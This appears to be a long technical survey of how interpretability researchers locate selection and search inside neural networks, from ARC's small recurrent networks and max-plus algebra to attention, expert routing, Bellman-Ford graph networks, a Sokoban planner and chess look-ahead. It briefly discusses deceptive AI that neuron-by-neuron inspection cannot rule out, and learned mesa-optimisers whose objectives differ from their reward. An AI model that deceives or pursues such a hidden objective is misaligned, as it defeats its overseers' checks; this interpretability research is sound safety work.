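Someone asked in a reply whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane answered after "a big detour into tropical geometry". He worked out which ReLUs are on at each step and found this sequence quite stable after a large number arrives. Once the sequence is known, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, which differs for each pair of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. Three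 directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the logits when the largest comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first.

This is progress, but it leaves out the source of the errors. Keane's formula takes only the two largest numbers as inputs and in effect sets the other eight to zero. According to a comment in the same thread, the network's accuracy rises to 100% if you do the same to its inputs. The other eight numbers must therefore cause the 4.7% of wrong answers, and the formula would predict almost none of those errors.

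The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for wide feedforward networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. Training is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC had also attempted a mechanistic estimate for a trained selection model before *AlgZoo*. Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) studied a small transformer that outputs the maximum of its inputs.

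Even ARC is uncertain about the prospects for larger models. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. According to the same post, nobody can use the weights of GPT-5.6, a large language model, to predict how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem.

### What max-plus algebra adds

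Most of ARC's analysis needs only piecewise linear functions and the identity that writes a maximum with one ReLU, but the five neurons can also be described in tropical terms. After ten numbers, neuron 7 is max(0, x0, …, x9) − x9, whose Newton polytope is a simplex with 11 corners. The polytopes of neurons 6 and 1 are faces of that simplex, each missing one corner. In the three-candidate network, the carrying units added extra segments to the triangle. Here the joint maximum appears in individual neurons of a trained network without extra segments, at least after rounding the weights.

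However, you can see this only if you simplify along the way. After three numbers, the standard recurrence already writes neuron 2 as the difference between max(x0, 0) + max(0, x0, x1) and max(x0, 0), which share the term max(x0, 0). ARC's researchers avoided this by recognising the running maximum and substituting it at each step.

Thinking about ties and orderings also makes the problem look smaller. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, but the right answer depends only on which numbers are largest and second-largest. There are 90 such combinations, each covering 40,320 orderings, and Keane's matrices correspond to these 90. If the on/off sequence is stable within each combination, most of the 10^32 possible activation patterns are irrelevant. This stability has not yet been shown for lists in which all ten numbers vary.

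The algebra is less help with the rest of the network, because only the comparison of values looks like max-plus arithmetic. The spiral is a rotation of the hidden state, and the ReLUs seldom switch as positions and sizes change, so the network seems to recover the position mainly by linear operations. Tropical geometry also doesn't give the probability that a random list falls in a given region, which ARC needs for its estimates.

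### Is a partial explanation enough?

ARC's standard may be far too strict for detecting selection. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse-engineering and now prefers to work directly on practical problems and measure progress empirically. For selection, it may not matter whether an explanation predicts an accuracy of 95.3% or 97%. The circuit formed by neurons 2 and 4 already shows a comparison between a new candidate and the best so far, and which weights perform it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) likewise locates an approximate argmax in the weights of a network that plays a puzzle game, without explaining the rest of the network.

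The running maximum is also easy to search for. Rescaling the two neurons changes the weights between them but not the product of those weights, which is about −1. It also doesn't change the weight from each neuron to itself, which is about +1 for neuron 2 and −1 for neuron 4. A program could check all 240 ordered pairs of the sixteen neurons for these values almost instantly, and the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of neurons. This would take far less computation than expanding polynomials or listing regions.

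But ARC's researchers knew to look for maxima because they knew the network had to find the second-largest number. Looking only for this pattern would also miss every other way of computing a maximum. For safety, it may be more important to show that a network contains no search, and understanding five neurons can't show that about the other eleven. Winer makes the related point that deception depends on how components interact, so inspecting neurons one at a time can't rule it out.

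Interventions on the trained network also give less clear results than those on the designed circuits. According to a comment on LessWrong, almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy. This suggests that the network uses all its neurons, but it doesn't show which ones compare numbers and which store or output positions. A better test would change one input at a time and check whether neurons 2 and 4 respond only when that input overtakes the current maximum, and whether editing their values changes the answer as the theory predicts.

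Tiny networks could also be misleading in the other direction, by looking more tangled than larger ones. With only sixteen neurons for ten positions, this network may have to use each neuron for several functions that a larger network could keep separate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that ordinary flaws in older architectures caused much of the apparent tangle. Even if he is right, researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce a choice.

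The recurrent design also limits what we can learn about training from these networks. Because the numbers arrive one at a time, keeping a running maximum is the natural solution. A feedforward network that receives them all at once might learn something quite different. Still, ARC has released five more networks with 16 hidden units and ten inputs, trained from different random starting points. Searching them for the same pair of neurons would show whether training reliably produces a running maximum or did so only once.

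## Attention, expert routing and max-plus layers: selection built into the architecture

The network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers had only ReLUs, so it had to learn weights that compute a running maximum. Other architectures have a built-in step that compares options. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers score positions in the text and draw most heavily on the high-scoring ones. Many also send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. You can see from the design where these models make comparisons. It is less clear how close each comparison comes to picking a single winner, and whether the options are ones a search would compare.

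### From a weighted average to a single winner

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each position. At each position, an attention head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the inner product of that position's query with every available key, which gives the scores x1, …, xn. It then outputs a weighted average of the values, where the weight of position j is e^{x_j/ε} / Σ e^{x_i/ε}, the softmax of the scores at temperature ε. Standard transformers set ε to the square root of the number of entries in each key vector.

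For n scores, the smooth maximum introduced earlier is ε·log Σ e^{x_i/ε}. Let M be the largest score. The sum includes e^{M/ε}, and none of its n terms is larger, so

e^{M/ε} ≤ Σ e^{x_i/ε} ≤ n·e^{M/ε}

Taking logarithms and multiplying by ε gives

M ≤ ε·log Σ e^{x_i/ε} ≤ M + ε·log n

The smooth maximum equals the upper bound when all the scores tie, and both bounds tend to M as ε goes to zero. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) uses this limit to treat smooth and max-plus networks as one family indexed by ε. It also notes that the smooth maximum's derivatives with respect to the scores are the softmax weights. As ε shrinks, these weights tend to the gradient of the exact maximum, which identifies the largest score.

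The table applies this to the earlier selection example, with scores 1.25, 2.00 and 1.75 and contents 7, −3 and 4. The contents now serve as the values.

| ε | Smooth maximum | Upper bound | Softmax weights | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.811 | 3.099 | 0.210, 0.444, 0.346 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 2.008 | 2.110 | 0.001, 0.924, 0.076 | −2.46 |
| 0.01 | 2.000 | 2.011 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | −3.00 |

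At ε = 1 the head averages, and its output is positive even though the winner's content is −3. At ε = 0.1 the smooth maximum is within 0.01 of the true maximum, but the output is still off by more than 0.5, so a head can approximate the value of the maximum well and still select rather badly.

### What attention tends to

As the temperature goes to zero, attention tends to the value at the highest-scoring position, provided that position is unique. Alpay and Senturk (2026) derive this limit in a proof in *The Geometry of Thought*, but then wrongly equate it with a matrix product in max-plus algebra, which outputs max(x_j + v_j) over all positions j, where x_j is the score and v_j the value at position j. With scores (1, 0) and values (0, 5), attention tends to 0, but the formula gives max(1 + 0, 0 + 5) = 5.

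If the formula were correct, a stack of attention layers would carry out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds best paths through a graph. The paper offers this as an account of step-by-step reasoning in language models. In its own example, the direct link from node 0 to node 3 has weight 5, but the best route goes through node 1 and has a total weight of 4 + 4 = 8. Hard attention at node 3 would compare only the weights of the incoming links, which are 5, 4 and 1, and copy from node 0. It never adds up the weights along a route. The paper contains no experiments, so nothing else in it supports the claim about reasoning.

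*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) cites the path-finding result as established, but its own theorem gives the correct limit. For fixed keys, hard attention divides query space into convex cells, one for each key that can score highest, and returns that key's value throughout the cell. The scores determine the boundaries between cells and the values determine the output within each cell, the same division of roles as in the circuit of argmax units and gates.

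The max-plus formula does appear if the values themselves grow as e^{v_j/ε}. As ε → 0, ε times the logarithm of the output then tends to max(x_j + v_j) − max(x_j), which is 5 − 1 = 4 in the example above. A trained model's values don't change with the temperature in this way, and Su and Liu call the construction a "formal algebraic device".

Their account does make sensible use of the Newton polytope. The highest score is a tropical polynomial in the query, and its Newton polytope is the convex hull of the keys. A key inside the hull can never score strictly higher than every other key. Suppose the keys are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, 0). The last key scores 0 for every query, and the other three scores add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. Linear programming can test whether a key lies inside the hull without listing the hull's faces. With high-dimensional keys, though,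 most keys are probably corners of the hull, so the test may exclude few positions.

Su and Liu mainly count regions. With H heads and N positions there are up to N^H combinations of winners, or about 5 × 10^21 for 8 heads and 512 positions. They prove that with d-dimensional vectors and L layers, the largest possible number of regions grows as N^(L·min(H, d − 1)). The lower bound comes from specially constructed weights, so it doesn't show how many regions training produces, and the earlier objection that individual regions are mostly noise applies here too. Their simplified model varies one query while the keys stay fixed, and it leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. In a full attention layer the keys also depend on the input, and the walls are generally curved.

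### How large a lead is enough

Changing the temperature never changes which position has the largest weight, as Su and Liu point out. But the largest weight can still be small. They also prove that if the winner leads every other score by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

D·(N − 1)·e^{−δ/ε}

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. Take ε = 1 and 1,000 positions. With a lead of 5, the bound is 6.7·D, which is useless, and if all 999 rivals are exactly 5 behind, the winner gets only 13% of the weight. To guarantee an error below 1% of D, the lead has to be about 11.5. With 100,000 positions it has to be about 16.1. A head that selects cleanly in a short text may therefore blur its choice in a long one, unless its scores spread out as the text grows.

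### Choosing experts

Mixture-of-experts layers make a hard selection at any softmax temperature. A small router gives each of N subnetworks, called experts, a score that is an affine function of the input. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those k scores. The output can jump when one expert replaces another, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous.

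Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, write the choice as a tropical polynomial with one term for each combination of experts. For two experts out of three it is

max(z1 + z2, z1 + z3, z2 + z3)

Choosing 4 experts out of 16 gives a max-plus expression with 1,820 terms. Expressions this large rarely have a short exact test, but here checking whether a particular combination wins takes only 48 comparisons, one between each of its 4 members and each of the 12 other experts. Su, Gong and their co-authors prove that all the other inequalities follow from these 48.

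The paper's claims about capacity are weaker. It compares layers that each take five inputs and use 20 ReLUs at a time. An ordinary layer has at most 21,700 linear regions. For a layer that picks 4 of 16 experts, the paper multiplies this by the 1,820 possible combinations to get about 39.5 million, assuming that each combination is selected for some input. With only five inputs, this is impossible. By Radon's theorem, you can split any eight of the router's scores into two groups such that a weighted average of one group equals a weighted average of the other for every input. The members of one group can therefore never all outscore the members of the other. One of the groups has at most four experts, so the router can never choose a combination that includes all of that group and none of the other. The layer is also not linear within each region when it picks more than one expert, because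 the softmax weights vary with the input. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no region count from a trained model.

You don't need geometry to find the selection in an expert-routing layer, because the router is a separate, labelled part of the model. But choosing which subnetwork processes a token is very different from choosing a move or a plan. Finding a maximum proves nothing, because every ReLU contains one, and finding a router or attention head raises the same problem. Both score candidates and favour the best, so they nearly meet the definition of selection even in models that do no search. You also need to know what the candidates represent, which can't be determined from the algebra.

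### Attention made of maxima

*Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that computes max(x_j + v_j). The head takes logarithms of its inputs, replacing negative or zero inputs with −∞, and computes queries, keys and values by max-plus matrix products. The score of a key k for a query q is minus the gap between the largest and smallest entries of q − k. For q = (0, 2, 1) and k = (0, 1, 3), the difference is (0, 1, −2), so the score is −3. Adding the same number to every entry of k leaves the score unchanged. For each coordinate of the values, the head adds each key's score to its value and takes the maximum, then exponentiates the result to return to ordinary numbers.

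You can read the winning position for each coordinate directly, but this is not quite selection in the earlier sense, because the winner depends on the values as well as the scores. With scores −1 and −3 and values 0 and 5, the second position has the lower score but wins because its sum is 2, against −1 for the first. Changing a losing candidate's content can therefore make it win, whereas it had no effect in the earlier intervention test. Different coordinates can also take their values from different positions. The operation is better suited to adding up costs or rewards step by step, and the main theorem of Hashemi and colleagues concerns algorithms of that kind.

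They prove that T layers with N heads each can carry out T steps of a max-plus recursion on a graph with N nodes.

Hashemi and colleagues compared this design with standard softmax attention and an adaptive softmax on eleven algorithmic tasks, keeping depth, width and number of heads the same. They tested each model on inputs longer than those in training, on larger numbers, and on inputs perturbed to cause mistakes. The tropical version did best in 29 of the 33 comparisons. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

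| Task | Test | Standard | Adaptive | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the k-th smallest number | Longer lists | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Find the k-th smallest number | Larger numbers | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Does any subset add up to a target? | Longer lists | 18% | 30% | 80% |
| Do any three numbers add up to a target? | Longer lists | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Do any three numbers add up to a target? | Larger numbers | 28% | 30% | 25% |

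The first task is the closest to selection, and the gain there is large. The researchers suggest that the models learn the structure of the algorithm instead of the training data. That claim seems too strong for a score of 68%, since a model that had fully learned the rule would get lists of any length right. They have not shown that the design works for language or images, and they warn that the max-plus operations could be slow at scale.

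### Layers with one responsible neuron

*On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero, 2026) studies an image classifier in which a single neuron determines each class score. After a layer rescales the pixels, each hidden neuron adds a weight to each of its inputs and takes the minimum. For each class, the network then adds further weights to the hidden neurons' outputs and takes the maximum as the score.

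Before training, each hidden neuron stores one training image and outputs a negative multiple of the largest pixel difference between that image and the new one. The network therefore picks the class of the nearest stored image. Suppose it stores (0.2, 0.9) for class 1 and (0.8, 0.4) for class 2, and the new image is (0.3, 0.5). The largest differences are 0.4 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2, so class 1 wins, and the second pixel determines class 1's score. Training changes the weights, so the neurons no longer correspond to stored images, but you can still trace each class score to one neuron and one pixel.

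Enaieh and colleagues use this to calculate how far a single pixel would have to change for a neuron of the other class to match the winning neuron. They tested the measure on 28 × 28-pixel chest X-rays, using a network with 25 hidden neurons. To check whether it finds the pixels that matter, they greyed out pixels in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence in its prediction. This average would stay near 0.8 for a meaningless ranking and fall towards 0.5 for a good one. It was 0.540 for their measure, compared with 0.559 for SHAP and 0.736 for integrated gradients, two standard methods, of which SHAP works on any model. Their measure was also about 40 times faster than SHAP.

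The classifier was right on 487 of 624 test images (78%), while always giving the more common answer would score 62.5%. The winner is easy to identify, but the network is not very accurate and relies partly on background pixels.

### Transformers trained to find a maximum

Ordinary attention can also learn to select. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

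Multiplying the relevant weight matrices gives a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, one for each pairing of a number in the last position with a number being attended to. A single pattern accounts for almost all of the table, with a singular value about 620 times the next largest. Whichever number is in the last position, the score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in the number being attended to, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. A second table shows that attending to a number mainly raises the output for that same number. The head therefore attends most to the largest number and copies it. Removing the part of the scores that depends on position made no difference to accuracy.

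This is selection at a moderate temperature. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, at the average slope, the 50 gets only 53% of the weight and the three 49s share the other 47%. The model can still answer correctly because its answer is the number with the highest output, so the last part of the selection happens after the head, as in the networks that find the second-largest number.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

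| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic proof without a tighter way of bounding sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Because attention takes weighted averages, a model that gets all the relevant simplified inputs right must also get the full input right. The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all such triples by relying on the pattern in the scores and using worst-case bounds for everything the pattern leaves out. The leftover parts of each matrix are small, but the proofs don't track how they combine, so the bounds must allow for them reinforcing one another. The bounds were tighter for models whose score table was closer to a single pattern,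 so the gap between proved and true accuracy partly measures how good the explanation is.

The analysis needed matrix products and singular values but no tropical geometry. It shows that the function selects and where in the weights the selection happens, for a head whose task the researchers already knew. Finding the pattern takes little computation, but the computation needed for the cubic proof that it works grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For 100,000 tokens that cube is 10^15, and this is for one head with nothing after it.

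### Smooth and gated activations

Transformers alternate attention with feed-forward layers, which in current language models mostly use smooth, gated activations instead of ReLUs. As with the GELU, smoothness alone is a fairly small problem. The SiLU, t/(1 + e^{−t}), never differs from the ReLU by more than about 0.28. Miñoza and colleagues relate both the GELU and the SiLU to the ReLU through the same parameter ε, and the scaled SiLU, t/(1 + e^{−t/ε}), is within 0.28·ε of the ReLU.

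The trick for carrying values forward remains exact, since SiLU(t) − SiLU(−t) = t and the same holds for GELU, but the comparisons become approximate. If each match in a tournament computes a + GELU(b − a), its result can be off by 0.17, so ten rounds can be off by 1.7. That hardly matters if the scores range over hundreds, but it could hide the winner if the best candidates are less than 1 apart.

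Gating is a bigger problem. A typical gated unit computes SiLU(u)·w, where u and w are both linear functions of the layer's input. Sharpening the SiLU into a ReLU gives ReLU(u)·w, which is still a product. If u and w both equal x, this is x² for positive x, so no zero-temperature limit makes the unit piecewise linear. Approximating x² with an error below 0.01 for x between 0 and 10 takes 36 straight pieces, and none of the bends between them corresponds to a comparison. It is probably better to keep the product and treat u as a gate that controls how much of w passes through. The selection circuit needed four ReLUs to build a gate like this.

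Whether the hard version of a model is close enough depends on the inputs its heads and units receive. Alpay and Senturk leave to future work the question of how close practical models come to hard attention. Su and Liu bound the error for a given lead, but their main text does not report the leads in any trained model. The slope of 1.236 is a direct measurement, but only for a tiny transformer with one task. For a language model, researchers could record how far the top score leads at each head on ordinary text and compare this with the lead required for the number of positions. They could then make one head at a time copy only from its top position. If the model's output stays the same, that head was already working as a selector.

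## Shortest paths, Sokoban and chess: networks that search

Search usually takes many comparisons, each building on the results of earlier ones, whereas an attention head or an expert router compares its options only once. Max-plus algebra exactly describes the entire search for the shortest route through a graph, and researchers have trained networks to carry out this search. They have also found planning in networks that learned to play Sokoban and chess without being given an algorithm.

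### Shortest paths as matrix multiplication

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from a starting node to every other node of a graph. It is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller versions of it. In each round, every node v updates its distance to

d′(v) = min over all u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Here w(u, v) is the length of the link between u and v. It is infinite if there is no link, and 0 if u = v. This update is a matrix product in min-plus algebra, where taking the minimum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Min-plus algebra is max-plus algebra with the signs reversed, since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

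Take four nodes S, A, B and T, with links SA = 4, SB = 1, AB = 2, AT = 1 and BT = 6. The matrix of link lengths is

| | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| T | ∞ | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Starting from S and multiplying by this matrix three times gives the distances:

| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
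| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

After k rounds, each distance is the length of the shortest route with at most k links. In round 3, T's old distance is 5, the route through A has length 3 + 1 = 4, and the route through B has length 1 + 6 = 7. T's new distance is the smallest of these, 4, along the route S–B–A–T.

If we treat the link lengths as variables, the final distance to T is

min(SA + AT, SB + BT, SB + AB + AT, SA + AB + BT)

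which here is min(5, 7, 4, 12). In most of the earlier expansions, the terms recorded combinations of active units. Here each term is a candidate route and its value is the candidate's score. The gradient identifies the winner, because it is 1 for the links SB, AB and AT and 0 for the other two. Shortening SA has no effect until it drops below 3, when S–A–T becomes the shortest route. This is how a selection should respond to interventions.

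The expansion still grows very quickly. A graph of ten nodes with a link between every pair has 109,601 routes between two given nodes that visit no node twice, and each route needs its own term. On the same graph, Bellman–Ford needs only 810 additions and 810 pairwise comparisons. A ReLU network can perform the comparisons using min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so a small set of weights can implement a search over a huge number of plans.

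### Training a network to run Bellman–Ford

Training can find such weights if the architecture supplies part of the computation. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied graph neural networks, which store numbers at each node and update them using the neighbouring nodes. In their design, a small ReLU network processes each neighbour's numbers together with the length of the link. The node then takes the minimum of the results and passes it through a second small ReLU network. The minimum is built in, so training only has to fit the two ReLU networks.

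The simplest version has five parameters:

d′(v) = ReLU(c · min over u of ReLU(p·d(u) + q·w(u, v) + b) + e)

This is an exact Bellman–Ford round whenever b ≥ 0, cp = cq = 1 and cb + e = 0, for example when p = q = 2, c = ½ and b = e = 0. Nerem and colleagues prove that if the network's error on all of eight tiny graphs, each with one or two links, is below ε/20, its distances on any graph are correct to within a factor of 1 ± ε, plus or minus ε.

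Larger networks have more ways to fit a few examples, so the main theorem also requires sparsity, which the training objective encourages by adding a fixed penalty for every nonzero parameter. A network that performs K rounds of Bellman–Ford with L layers, and whose small ReLU networks have m layers each, needs at least mL + mK + K nonzero parameters, or ten when K, L and m are all 2. If the training data include certain small graphs and the objective is close enough to its lowest possible value, the network must approximate K rounds of Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size.

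Gradient descent can't minimise a count of parameters directly, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values in their experiments. They trained a two-layer network to perform two rounds, then ran it three times in a row to get six. The table shows the average relative error on random graphs.

| Nodes | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, penalty |
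|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

With the sparsity penalty, you can read the algorithm from the weights. The first layer multiplies distances and link lengths by the same number a. The second multiplies distances by 1/a and link lengths by 1, which restores the original scale. Developers rarely train game-playing networks or language models with a built-in minimum and a strong sparsity penalty, so the weights of those networks are unlikely to be this tidy.

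The network also outputs only the length of the best route. Recovering the route requires recording which neighbour gave the minimum at each node, or calculating the gradient.

### What subtraction adds

*Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) describes Bellman–Ford as a pure dynamic program, meaning a fixed sequence of additions and maxima (or minima). Any such program is a tropical circuit, and a ReLU network can copy it. ReLU networks can also subtract, by using negative weights.

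Subtraction greatly reduces the number of operations needed to find a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the nodes. Jukna and Seiwert proved in 2019 that every pure dynamic program for this problem needs exponentially many operations. ReLU networks of polynomial size can solve it because they can subtract.

One method that uses subtraction removes the nodes one at a time. To remove a node x, find the cost m of its cheapest link and add m to a running total. Then change the cost of the link between each remaining pair u and v to

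min(w(u, v), w(u, x) + w(v, x) − m)

If x's lowest-weight link goes to u, then w(u, x) = m and the second quantity equals w(v, x). The rule therefore merges x into u, and the subtraction prevents the link between them from being counted twice.

In the graph above, T's shortest link has length 1, and AB becomes min(2, 1 + 6 − 1) = 2. Next, S's shortest link has length 1, and AB becomes min(2, 4 + 1 − 1) = 2. Only AB is left, so the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Ten fully linked nodes have 100 million spanning trees, but this method updates only 120 link lengths.

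In Bellman–Ford, every number in a comparison is the length of some route. Here, if neither u nor v is x's nearest neighbour, the second quantity may not be the length of any link or set of links. A detector built to find Bellman–Ford's pattern could therefore miss a network that searches this way.

Hertrich and Stargalla asked whether multiplying by positive constants could partly replace subtraction. This was plausible because fractional weights had allowed shallower networks to compute the maximum. They proved that it doesn't help enough for directed spanning trees, whose links all point towards a root. For n nodes, a circuit with only maxima, sums and positive scaling needs at least about (9/7)^n operations, ignoring polynomial factors, while a network with subtraction needs at most on the order of n³ units.

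They also proved an exponential lower bound for the assignment problem, such as finding the best way to match n workers to n jobs. It is not known whether polynomial-size ReLU networks can solve that problem exactly. For undirected spanning trees, the exponential bound for ordinary tropical circuits might not hold once scaling is allowed, although Hertrich and Stargalla expect it to.

Although these results concern only exact computation, they count against using small max-plus circuits as the only template for search.

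### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a family of recurrent networks that play the game well without a built-in search algorithm or model of the rules. The most studied version has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs its layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

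*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained such a network on 250 million moves, after which the network solved 97.3% of new levels. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. A probe with 160 parameters predicted whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction, from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square.

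These predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves at the start of a level, the predictions improved during the 15 extra ticks, as you would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to suppress the short route and start the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates, with vectors from untrained probes as the baseline.

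| Layer | Player's route | Baseline | Box's route | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans control the moves. It doesn't show how the network compares two plans, because the intervention suppresses one and promotes the other at the same time.

### How one route beats another

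In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights of a network with the same design. They found that they could read plans directly from individual channels. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the memory of these channels at every step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

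The weights between channels are 3 × 3 grids called kernels, which the network applies at every square. Some kernels extend a route by one square in the channel's direction, and weaker kernels let it turn. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels spread back along the route, erasing dead ends. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive, the erasing stopped in 85.1% of the cases tested in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of those in channels for the next few moves.

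They also used the kernels to help the network solve larger boards. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, the activity faded along long routes. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 reduced the fading and let the network solve some levels as large as 40 × 40.

The network extends routes one square at a time, much as Bellman–Ford extends them one link per round. It uses a separate set of kernels to choose between routes. At each square, the channels for imminent moves in different directions suppress one another, leaving the strongest one active. In a level with two equally good routes, the route with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

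A simplified version with ReLUs shows how this can work. Suppose the two directions have strengths x1 and x2, and each tick replaces them with

x1′ = ReLU(x1 − ½x2) and x2′ = ReLU(x2 − ½x1)

| Tick | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.2375 | 0 |

The gap grows by half on each tick until one direction reaches zero. It takes three ticks to turn the close contest into a clear choice. In the trained network, each direction's channels also have positive weights to themselves, which help keep the winning direction active.

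The strengths don't measure the length of a route. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one.

The network usually finds short routes because they connect sooner. Bellman–Ford also reaches nearby nodes first when every link has length 1, so the two procedures often choose the same route on ordinary levels. Unlike the network, however, Bellman–Ford stores route lengths and compares them. If you inferred a min-plus formula from the network's choices on ordinary levels, you would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network compares lengths too.

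The difference also matters for the safety concern about learned objectives. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but the planning circuit has no explicit penalty for length. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network an example of the learned optimisers, or mesa-optimisers, that Hubinger and colleagues described, and they consider the difference between its objective and its reward harmless.

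The suppression appeared early in training, after about 19 million of the 2 billion steps. They tracked it with an index that compares the average weight from a direction to itself with the average weight between directions:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The index equals 1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second is negative, however small they are. It therefore measures whether the signs are right, but not whether the suppression is strong enough to settle a contest. Four other networks, trained from different starting points, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression.

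### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes each of the 64 squares as one position in its input sequence.

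They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move (the "third move"). To find where the network stores information about this line, they replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from a slightly altered board.

In layer 10, the square where the third move ends was unusually important. Replacing its activations reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average effect was only 0.55 for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends.

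One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only the attention weight between these two squares to zero, out of the head's 4,096 for each board, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the square where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

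This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Altering the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other.

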